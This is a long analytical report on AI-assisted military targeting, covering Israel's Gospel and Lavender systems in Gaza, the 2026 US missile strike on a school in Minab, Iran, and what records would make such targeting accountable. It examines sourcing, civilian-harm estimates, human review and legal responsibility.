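Suppose a force has planned strikes on 200 buildings, and civilians are sheltering in 20 of them. A program correctly warns about 18 of the 20 but also raises 18 false alarms. Staff who check every warning will find the civilians in all 18 buildings and waste some time on the false alarms. Staff who tire of false alarms and ignore half the warnings will probably miss the civilians in nine of those 18 buildings. The same scepticism protects people when the program nominates targets.

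A sensible officer would need far less evidence to act on a warning not to strike than on a target nomination, since a false alarm usually causes only a delay. The Israeli experiments can't show whether soldiers make that distinction, because the soldiers were always deciding whether to approve a strike. The Australian clips come closer to testing it, because a correct label on a person with a camera was in effect a warning not to shoot, but there is no evidence that the cadets heeded it.

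People who distrust machines can also trust human sources too much. The Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence most strongly when the expected civilian harm was high, which is also when human reports need the most scrutiny. No algorithm was involved at the river near Kunduz, where Colonel Klein relied on an informant on the phone when he ordered the strike.

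## What changed when Israel automated the production of targets in Gaza?

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. In the first 35 days of the war that followed, the Israeli military attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza, or about 430 a day, according to official figures cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues. In early November, the military announced that a program called Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Most of what outsiders know about such programs comes from Israeli soldiers who spoke to reporters anonymously, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel.

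### From data to a bombed house

Before the war, Israeli analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it, and it entered the "target bank", a list of sites and people the military could attack when it chose.

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) speeds up the search for buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers. It combines the output of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite images and social media. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer told the Washington Post, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

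+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, describes how the Lavender program identified people as targets. Engineers gave the program data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it identified features they shared, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones often. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers decided what score was high enough to put someone on the target list. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and sent an alert when one entered his family home. An officer then estimated how many civilians were inside, and if the number was within the limit, the air force could bomb the house.

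The military says that these programs only help analysts compare existing intelligence and that an analyst must examine every target independently. It told the Post that the programs had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". But a process in which software scores people for possible attack isn't strictly human-led, even if an officer approves every strike.

### Where the figures come from

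+972 Magazine interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Kingsley and his colleagues carried out the largest investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), for the *New York Times*. They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, read dozens of military records, and checked the orders they describe with officers who knew about those orders.

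| Figure | Who reported it, and on what evidence | The military's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 new targets a day, against 50 a year before | Aviv Kohavi, just retired as chief of staff, in a 2023 interview | The claim came from its own former chief |
| 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | +972 Magazine, from four officers | Denied that such a kill list exists |
| About 10% of them marked in error | +972 Magazine, from officers who described a check of several hundred names | An analyst must verify each target |
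| 20 seconds to check a name | +972 Magazine, from one officer | The same |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | +972 Magazine, from two officers; Kingsley, from a military order that allowed 20 | Its rules changed after 7 October but remained lawful |
| 500 civilians a day put at risk by all strikes together | Kingsley, from an order of 8 October | A precaution to cap the number of strikes |
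| More than 100 civilian deaths allowed for a senior commander | +972 Magazine and Kingsley, from several officers | It does not attack when the expected harm is excessive |

Kohavi's comparison implies that the software was about 700 times as fast as people, which is probably an overstatement. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told NPR that about 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel could produce around 200 in 10 to 12 days. By his estimate, Gospel was still at least 50 times as fast.

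The 500-a-day limit lasted two days. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, told the *Times* that officers might have read it as a quota to fill. After the limit was lifted, they could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

### Did officers approve people in 20 seconds?

The 20-second figure comes from an officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. He said he used that time only to check that the target was a man. A woman's voice on the phone meant the program had probably made a mistake, because the groups' military wings have no women. The check couldn't catch the error B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The 20 seconds covered only this identity check, and approval also required an estimate of civilian harm, which came afterward.

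In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. Their only source is the Washington Post investigation, which partly supports them. It reports that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. But it also quotes a person who said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A soldier told the paper that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. At the start of the war, the military also reduced the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one.

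Kingsley also found that verification varied from unit to unit, according to at least eight officers. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

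Three investigations found people who described almost no review in some units, although the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far in dismissing the reports, but it would be wrong to describe the whole campaign as a series of 20-second approvals.

Short checks and accepted confidence levels are also compatible explanations. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. Commanders then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence. If that account is right, the checks became short because commanders had accepted the error rate.

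B. defended the arrangement, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October. This is a serious point in favour of the machine, and B.'s trust is the opposite of the distrust that Shereshevsky and his colleagues found in their experiments on Israeli personnel. But the people in those experiments were free to judge each strike, whereas the officers in Gaza said their superiors had essentially told them to treat Lavender's choice as an order.

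### Why did so many civilians die?

Gaza's health ministry, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters, counted more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months. Software errors, thin review, looser limits on civilian deaths and the large number of strikes could all have contributed. Because the effects of these causes multiply, nobody can assign each an exact share of the deaths, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

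If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the 37,000 people on its list at its peak, it wrongly marked 3,700. The true number could easily be higher. The length of the list depended on where officers set the passing score. B. said they attacked at a lower score on days when they ran short of targets, and a looser definition brought in police and civil defence workers. The 90% accuracy result may not have held at those settings. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have made the program more likely to pick civilians. People chose that data and changed that score, so even errors attributed to the software resulted partly from their decisions.

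But most of the civilians killed beside a correctly identified militant would have died even with perfect software. One officer gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians, mostly women and children. If the military carried out 1,000 strikes like that and 10% of the men were wrongly listed, the 900 correct strikes would kill 9,000 civilians and the 100 mistaken ones would kill 1,100, counting the men themselves. Perfect software would prevent about 11% of these civilian deaths, or about 32% if 30% of the men were wrongly listed. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would rule out all 1,000 strikes.

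The way officers estimated how many people were in a building may have done more harm than Lavender's mistakes. They often used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its prewar level. Kingsley reports that they then assumed the building had emptied at the same rate as the area around it. The model missed people whose phones had no power or signal, and it did not account for families crowding together in wartime.

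On 16 November 2023, Israel bombed a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was attacking a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, but two brothers who survived said 52 people were there when it was bombed. At least 42 of them died. If phone use had suggested that 80% of the neighbourhood had left (an invented figure), the model would have estimated that about three people were in the house, so a limit of 20 deaths would not have prevented the strike.

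This model needed no machine learning, only simple division using phone counts. From that November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that it was badly inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. For at least several weeks, little or nothing changed, and people chose to keep using the estimate despite the warnings.

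Better review would have saved some of the wrongly listed men and their families. It might also have saved the Malakas if someone had watched the house. The testimony about cursory review is credible, but it doesn't show how widespread such review was during the campaign.

The evidence on the limits on risk to civilians is the strongest, because it includes written orders and the military admits that its rules changed. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit had rarely risen to ten. The American general Peter Gersten said that in the war against Islamic State, the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

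The order came about two weeks before the blanket approval of Lavender that +972 Magazine describes. So the software can't have caused the limit, although some people familiar with Israeli practice told the Post that automation had made the shift easier.

The number of strikes was also partly a human choice. Commanders decided to attack every fighter regardless of rank, as well as lookouts and money changers, and pressed intelligence officers for more targets each day. But the software mattered more here, because staff could hardly have found tens of thousands of junior members without it. Israel hadn't routinely tracked them before the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

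The later fall in bombing and deaths also points to policy as a cause. On 5 November 2023, the high command began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat. By late January, nearly all such strikes needed special permission. Israel dropped or fired almost 15,000 munitions a month in October and November, and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May. According to the health ministry's figures, deaths averaged about 7,500 a month at first and about a third of that over the following year. The army still had its software during this decline, but it also had fewer houses left to bomb and was fighting a different kind of ground war, so the new rules can't explain the whole decline.

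Automation meant that one officer's decision could have very large effects. An officer told +972 Magazine that one day, when the number of attacks had fallen, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. It made sense to him at the time, but he later thought it was a serious decision that nobody at a high level had made. In a slower process, adding 1,200 names would have taken many people months, and any of them might have asked why.

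### When targets stop being scarce

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue in a joint article that fast target production is dangerous even when every strike is lawful. They say armies held back in the past because of moral scruples, practical limits and a shortage of known targets. Decision-support systems end the shortage, which matters most where hatred between the two sides has already weakened the scruples.

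Whether the strikes in Gaza were lawful is a separate and bitterly disputed question. One officer interviewed by +972 said that proportionality "did not exist" in practice, while the military says it weighed each attack individually. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that a court could accept all of the military's answers about individual attacks even if the attacks together left the city in ruins.

Targets seem to have stopped being scarce in Gaza. The air force went through much of its old target bank within days, 11 officers and officials told the *Times*. Soon afterwards, an Israeli colonel said that for the first time the military could produce new targets faster than it attacked them. Another officer said it hardly mattered if a strike on a junior militant fell through, because there were 36,000 more.

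The air force began to run short of munitions instead of targets. It used so many one-ton bombs that the kits that guide them started to run out. Officers said it used unguided bombs, which could bring down a whole house, on junior militants to save the expensive guided ones. One officer, E., said the military stopped the mass bombing of junior members after a week or two, mainly to save munitions in case of a war with Hezbollah. The remaining restraint was practical, and a larger supply of munitions would have removed it. If E. is right about the timing, much of this bombing happened before the blanket approval of Lavender, but +972's sources don't agree on the dates.

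Shereshevsky and Shany consider several remedies, including a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision support. The law might presume such a strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. They acknowledge that a high-value target would be hard to define. They also see a risk that the defending side would hide more of its fighters among civilians to make them harder to attack lawfully.

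Restricting strikes to high-value targets would address the problem in Gaza much better than a fixed limit on civilian deaths per strike. It would have ruled out attacks at home on junior militants, who made up most of Lavender's list. A per-strike limit doesn't cap total deaths, and Israel's own limit of 20 seems to have permitted more strikes than it prevented. Either rule would also give armies a reason to claim that a person had found the target, and an investigator would need the software's records to prove otherwise.

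Shereshevsky leaves open whether Gaza would have suffered less destruction without AI, and the evidence is mixed. Two people familiar with Gospel told the Post that refilling the target bank had let the campaign continue without interruption, which suggests that the campaign would otherwise have slowed. But when the air force ran out of targets in earlier Gaza wars, it sometimes bombed the same places twice to keep up the pressure, according to Yuval Abraham, who reported the Lavender story. Officers also described a mood of revenge in October 2023, and B. said the military destroyed four buildings when it knew the target was in one of them. An army seeking revenge and permitted to kill up to 20 civilians per strike would have destroyed a great deal even without AI. It probably would have killed fewer junior militants at home with their families, because it wouldn't have known where most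 of them lived.

### Who has answered for the strikes?

Kingsley reported that by December 2024 the military was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign. They had overseen a drone strike that killed several foreign aid workers, whom they mistook for militants. Prosecutors had charged nobody. A panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes, but the military's reviews had rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so the panel had few such counts to work from.

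Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, found 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the Israeli military said it was investigating, or would investigate, harm to civilians or other wrongdoing. Only one led to a prison sentence, for a reservist who had abused detainees. No court appears to have tried anyone for a strike that Gospel or Lavender helped to select.

Yossi Sariel, who championed the use of these systems and commanded the intelligence unit that built them, said in September 2024 that he would step down. He was under pressure for failing to foresee the attack on Israel, not for the bombing of Gaza. Some of his former colleagues blame that failure on his enthusiasm for AI, which they say made it harder for junior analysts to bring warnings to senior commanders.

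International courts have gone further, but slowly. In November 2024, the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, former defence minister Yoav Gallant, and a Hamas commander whom Israel said it had killed. The case against the two Israelis mainly concerns starvation and the blocking of aid. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold them responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians, but said the material they had supported findings on only two incidents. Israel rejects the allegations and disputes the court's jurisdiction. South Africa's separate genocide case at the International Court of Justice, which Israel also contests, concerns state responsibility and can't lead to prison sentences.

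In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that Sariel's old unit had stored huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

Investigators can identify human decisions to question. The order that allowed 20 deaths per strike has a date, a time and a text, and somebody in the high command issued it. If commanders did approve Lavender's lists knowing that one name in ten was wrong, a record of the sample check would help a prosecutor show what they knew. In these respects, Israeli commanders are easier to question than Sparrow's hypothetical officer, whose aircraft selected its own targets.

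A family that lost its house can't tell whether the program misclassified a son, whether he was carrying a militant's old phone, or whether officers correctly identified a fighter next door and accepted the family's deaths. The military may still have records that would answer this, including the man's score, the threshold used that day and the name of whoever added him to the tracking list. No outside investigator appears to have seen those records.

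## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The school's land had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. American records still listed the building as a military site.

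Reporters and American officials have traced the basic mistake in Minab to an old database entry, whereas families in Gaza usually can't find out which mistake killed their relatives. It is less clear why so many people failed to catch the error in Minab.

Reported death tolls vary. Iranian state media first reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died. Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By November, Iranian state television reported 168 dead, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

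### How much of the story is public?

Some of the evidence is public. Commercial satellite images show how the site changed over the years. Video from the day of the strike shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the IRGC base next door. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September.

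The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so almost everything known about what happened in the targeting process comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* and based partly on accounts from officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry. The other main account, a CNN report from July, relied on three people familiar with the decisions.

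Bloomberg's and CNN's sources agree that the intelligence was out of date, that a note about the changes at the site never reached the main database, and that Central Command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff. Bloomberg's sources put more emphasis on Maven, while CNN's put more on senior commanders. Officials describing an unpublished inquiry can choose what to leave out, and military staff may have reasons to blame software, budget cuts or their superiors.

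### A school with a military label

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The school operated openly, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

According to Just Security, news reports on the preliminary military inquiry attributed the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. American target data had been outdated before. In Syria in the mid-2010s, it was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

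Identifying the school might not have required newer pictures. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school already had its painted walls and soccer pitch. If the report is right, the pictures in the file may have shown a school to anyone looking for one. But RAND researchers found in 2022 that intelligence staff mostly look for the enemy.

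In 2019, one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the main database that staff use to develop targets. Commanders never received the note. A simple link between the two systems could have delivered it to them without AI.

### What did Maven do?

The site went into Maven with other potential targets, still under its old classification. The IRGC's navy was a high priority for Central Command because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day.

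In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check how each one served the operation's objectives. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. Multiple sources told CNN that Anthropic's language model Claude also sifted data and flagged potential targets during the war (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Nothing public appears to connect Claude to the choice of this building.

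There is also no public evidence that the software itself misidentified the school as a base. People had classified the building years earlier, and the software carried their classification forward. When Lyngaas wrote in May, it was unclear whether AI had contributed to the error at all. In September, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven. The officials couldn't explain why these personnel had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

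This would be an error of omission. Each target without a warning would have looked as if it had passed a check that Maven may never have run.

Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence. It also says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

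Palantir may be right about the contract, but its staff maintain the software inside Central Command's headquarters, so the company had some chance to learn what users believed. There is no public information on whether anyone at Palantir knew about this particular belief. The Pentagon had the greater duty to correct the belief, because it trained the users and gave them the targets.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, the functions have already caught some anomalies. Their addition counts against the system that Central Command used in February, which lacked a check that Palantir could build within months. It also supports using better software, since a program can repeat such a check on thousands of files, a task that would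 tire human reviewers.

American courts normally don't accept a later repair as proof that a company was negligent, partly because companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rule makes sense at trial, but anyone deciding whether to use the software can still learn from the repair.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

According to CNN, the Pentagon's target databases carried alerts that intelligence on some Iranian sites was out of date and needed review, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Straight Arrow News identifies the databases as MIDB and its eventual replacement, the AI-based platform MARS.

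Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old. "It was obviously old info," one source said in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had been updating the records but didn't finish in time. They started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones, such as the Minab compound, largely unverified.

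Checking the mobile targets first made military sense, since a rocket launcher can move overnight. But Central Command could have kept the unverified buildings off the first day's list, because a building will normally still be there the next day. The planners would probably answer that the opening strikes were meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and that a base attacked on the second day might be empty. That is a serious argument for attacking real bases early, but it is weaker when nobody had recently confirmed that the building was a base.

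Bloomberg's sources say personnel expected Maven to warn them about stale data, but CNN's sources say the databases already contained such warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings didn't carry over into Maven, or if commanders saw them and more junior staff did not. A software flaw would be partly to blame in the first case, while the failure would be almost entirely human in the second.

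A warning that a record is old is much weaker evidence that a target is civilian than a warning that the building is a school. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 targets carried a warning about an old record, and that 1% of those had become civilian sites. Each flagged target would be 99% likely to be military, but a commander who approved all 400 should have expected to hit about four civilian sites.

In the cold store example, the program ignored the children's clothes and no person saw them, so a possible crime became an innocent oversight. At Minab, the databases' warnings may have had the opposite effect, because commanders who read the alerts, understood the risk and went ahead would have come close to the legal definition of recklessness. Investigators would also have a record of the alerts, whereas people's doubts about a target often go unrecorded.

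### The reviewers who weren't there

No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are present, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of the posts. The cuts were only part of the reason for the missing review. The officials said there was also a decision not to involve the specialists in planning and operations, so even a full team might not have been consulted.

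Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) lists the safeguards that US forces had added in recent years, including several intelligence sources and teams to advise on the civilian environment. The organization said in March that a strike based on outdated information would suggest these safeguards had failed.

The officials could not say whether a review would have led anyone to question the school's inclusion as a target. A specialist who looked at this site probably would have raised questions, because the evidence was visible from above and the specialist's job was to look for it. But ten people couldn't have studied every target closely. If each review took an hour, 1,000 targets would take a ten-person team more than eight days at 12 hours a day, and one person almost three months. A team of ten would have had to choose which files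 to open, and the databases' alerts about old intelligence would have been a good place to start.

### Would a slower, human-led process have spared the school?

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Would slower work by people have caught it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The building kept its military label | Organisational | Probably not, since staff had nearly ten years and several reviews |
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate system | Organisational | Perhaps, if someone had time to search other systems |
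| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Human and organisational, and perhaps also software | Partly, since nobody could have relied on Maven, but the old label would have remained |
| Commanders bypassed the warnings | Human | Probably, if staff had used the time to check the flagged sites |
| No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Organisational | Probably, with the old team and time to use it |

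Slow human work did not prevent the error in the years before the war. People made the original classification, and those who later reviewed the building did not correct it. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade also involved an out-of-date database, although the staff had no AI and no list of 1,000 targets for the day.

In the final days of February, even an hour of attention to the target might have saved the school. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to check each target. This was a political decision, but Central Command could not have prepared and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours without software such as Maven.

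A slower campaign might also have spared the school by chance. CSIS estimates that before Maven, Central Command could have managed roughly 100 strikes that day. If it had picked 100 at random from the same 1,000 targets, the school would have had a one-in-ten chance of being among them. The real chance would have been higher, because the IRGC's navy was a priority. The timing also mattered, because 28 February was a Saturday, a normal school day in Iran. If the missiles had come a few days later, the war would probably have closed the school, and the same mistake might have destroyed an empty building.

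The case for human-led targeting is right that reviews need more time, but its argument against software is less convincing. More time and more reviewers would have given the children a much better chance of surviving. Removing every program would not have corrected the database, and would have removed the alerts about old intelligence. The staff who built the list needed software that showed them the 2019 note, and commanders willing to wait for someone to read it.

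### Who has accepted responsibility?

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. On 14 July, he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By then, officials had been telling reporters for four months that an American missile was probably responsible.

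Other officials have mostly pointed to the unfinished investigation and said that the United States does not target civilians. That may well be true, but the complaint is that US forces failed to check whether they were about to hit civilians. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress that the school stood on an active IRGC missile base, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. The base next door may have been a lawful target, but that didn't make the school one. Amnesty said that Iran should, where feasible, move civilians away from military sites, but this duty does not release an attacker from its own duties.

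A Pentagon official told CNN in May that the people who operate an AI tool and their chain of command, rather than the software, are responsible for using it lawfully. Hegseth has told senators that people, not AI, make the lethal decisions. Supporters of human-led targeting defend this principle of human responsibility. But the Pentagon has not said which operator or commander is responsible in the Minab case.

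The UN fact-finding mission has gone furthest in assigning responsibility. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the Minab target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

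The phrase "beyond negligence" matters because negligence is usually not enough for a war crime. But "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require, and a finding about a state doesn't convict any officer. A prosecutor would have to show what a particular commander knew. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. A commander who saw only a target file with no sign of a problem would have a far stronger defense than one who had read the warning.

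### An investigation without a published report

Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military opened a formal investigation in March and planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who fired the missiles. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings to the command in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises a second CNN report. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine mistakes going back years.

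The same report says that after a notable strike, intelligence analysts normally carry out a full review of the available information, usually led by the DIA. As of early July, nobody had ordered one for Minab. One source said the review couldn't take place during the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities.

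CNN's sources also said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from the interviews, so that only a few officers could see it. Commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used this information. If they didn't know which records had failed, or why, they could have made the same mistake with another building. This secrecy may have put more civilians at risk as well as denying the families an explanation.

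In July, Democratic senators demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon personnel that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. Draft defence bills in both chambers would require the Pentagon to release it to Congress.

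The elections passed without an official explanation. In late November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report on the war, said the Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike. By early December, there appeared to be no public report of anyone being disciplined. The Pentagon may have reprimanded people privately, but outsiders could not judge whether they were the right people.

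The Pentagon moved faster after earlier strikes in which people had chosen the target. It admitted the mistake in Kabul in less than three weeks and published a redacted report on the Kunduz hospital within seven months. The delay over Minab isn't obviously a result of using AI. Investigators seem to have established much of what happened by April, including the mistakes that involved software. Since then, the findings have been waiting for senior officials to decide to publish them.

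In November, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said that Tehran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the ICC, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that cites Iranian state television. The cases face serious obstacles. American law bars most damages claims over combat and over events abroad, and European courts generally treat foreign states as immune from claims about what their armed forces do in war. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member of the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but prosecutors could then also examine what Iranian officials have done there.

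## What would make AI-assisted targeting answerable?

After the strike in Minab, investigators could look up the school's old military label, an analyst's note from 2019 and, if CNN's sources are right, the alerts that commanders had bypassed. All of these were in databases, which are more reliable than memory. One argument for targeting software is that it could make armed forces more accountable in this way, because a program can log every input, recommendation and approval.

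### What a useful log would hold

An investigator at the cold store would want to reconstruct what the analyst saw on her screen and what she did with it, which takes much more than a record that she clicked "confirm".

| Entry in the log | What an investigator could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Date and source of each image, call and phone record | Whether the pictures were older than the families' arrival |
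| Version of the program, and the score needed for a flag | Whether someone had lowered the score that week |
| Buildings the program considered but did not show | Which alternatives the analyst never saw |
| What she opened, and for how long | Whether she looked at the photograph of the washing line |
| Warnings, doubts and refusals, and who overrode them | Whether anyone knew of the risk |
| The approver's name and the harm estimate on the screen | Whom to question first |
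| What later turned out to be in the building | How often similar flags are wrong |

If the army also keeps a working copy of that version of the program, an investigator can run it again on the same images. She can then remove one feature, such as the night traffic, and see whether the program still flags the building, a test nobody can run on an analyst's memory.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in June 2026 would require some of this. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* and Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* both call for records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions. But Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that the Senate's proposals give little guidance on what armed forces must keep to reconstruct a decision. For a machine learning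 program, "decision logic" could mean the stored model, a list of the features that most affected the score, or a chatbot's written explanation. The chatbot's explanation would be the easiest to read but might have little to do with how the program reached its score.

Logging also changes how people behave. An analyst who knows the system is timing her can leave a file open for ten minutes while she does something else. She may also stop typing her doubts into a record that could end up in court. Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns about a system without fear of reprisal, which might help.

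### The strike in Iraq that nobody could trace

On 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets.

A strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent. The Pentagon later accepted that the night's strikes had killed one civilian, and in January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence that didn't explain the strike. His brother says the family received no payment from the US military.

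The reporters asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

Both answers could be true, because investigators who never look for AI will find no indication of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. This makes the first answer much less reassuring than it sounds.

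A label on the target file would have settled whether AI had contributed. By 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was putting a standard disclosure on intelligence products made with AI, according to its director at the time. Such a disclosure helps an investigator only if it stays attached when an analyst copies the finding into a target file.

But the label "AI used: yes" in a log wouldn't have shown the family why al-Rawi died. The software might have picked out the wrong car. Or it might have picked out the right one, and the people who approved the strike might have failed to see a man standing beside it or accepted the risk to him.

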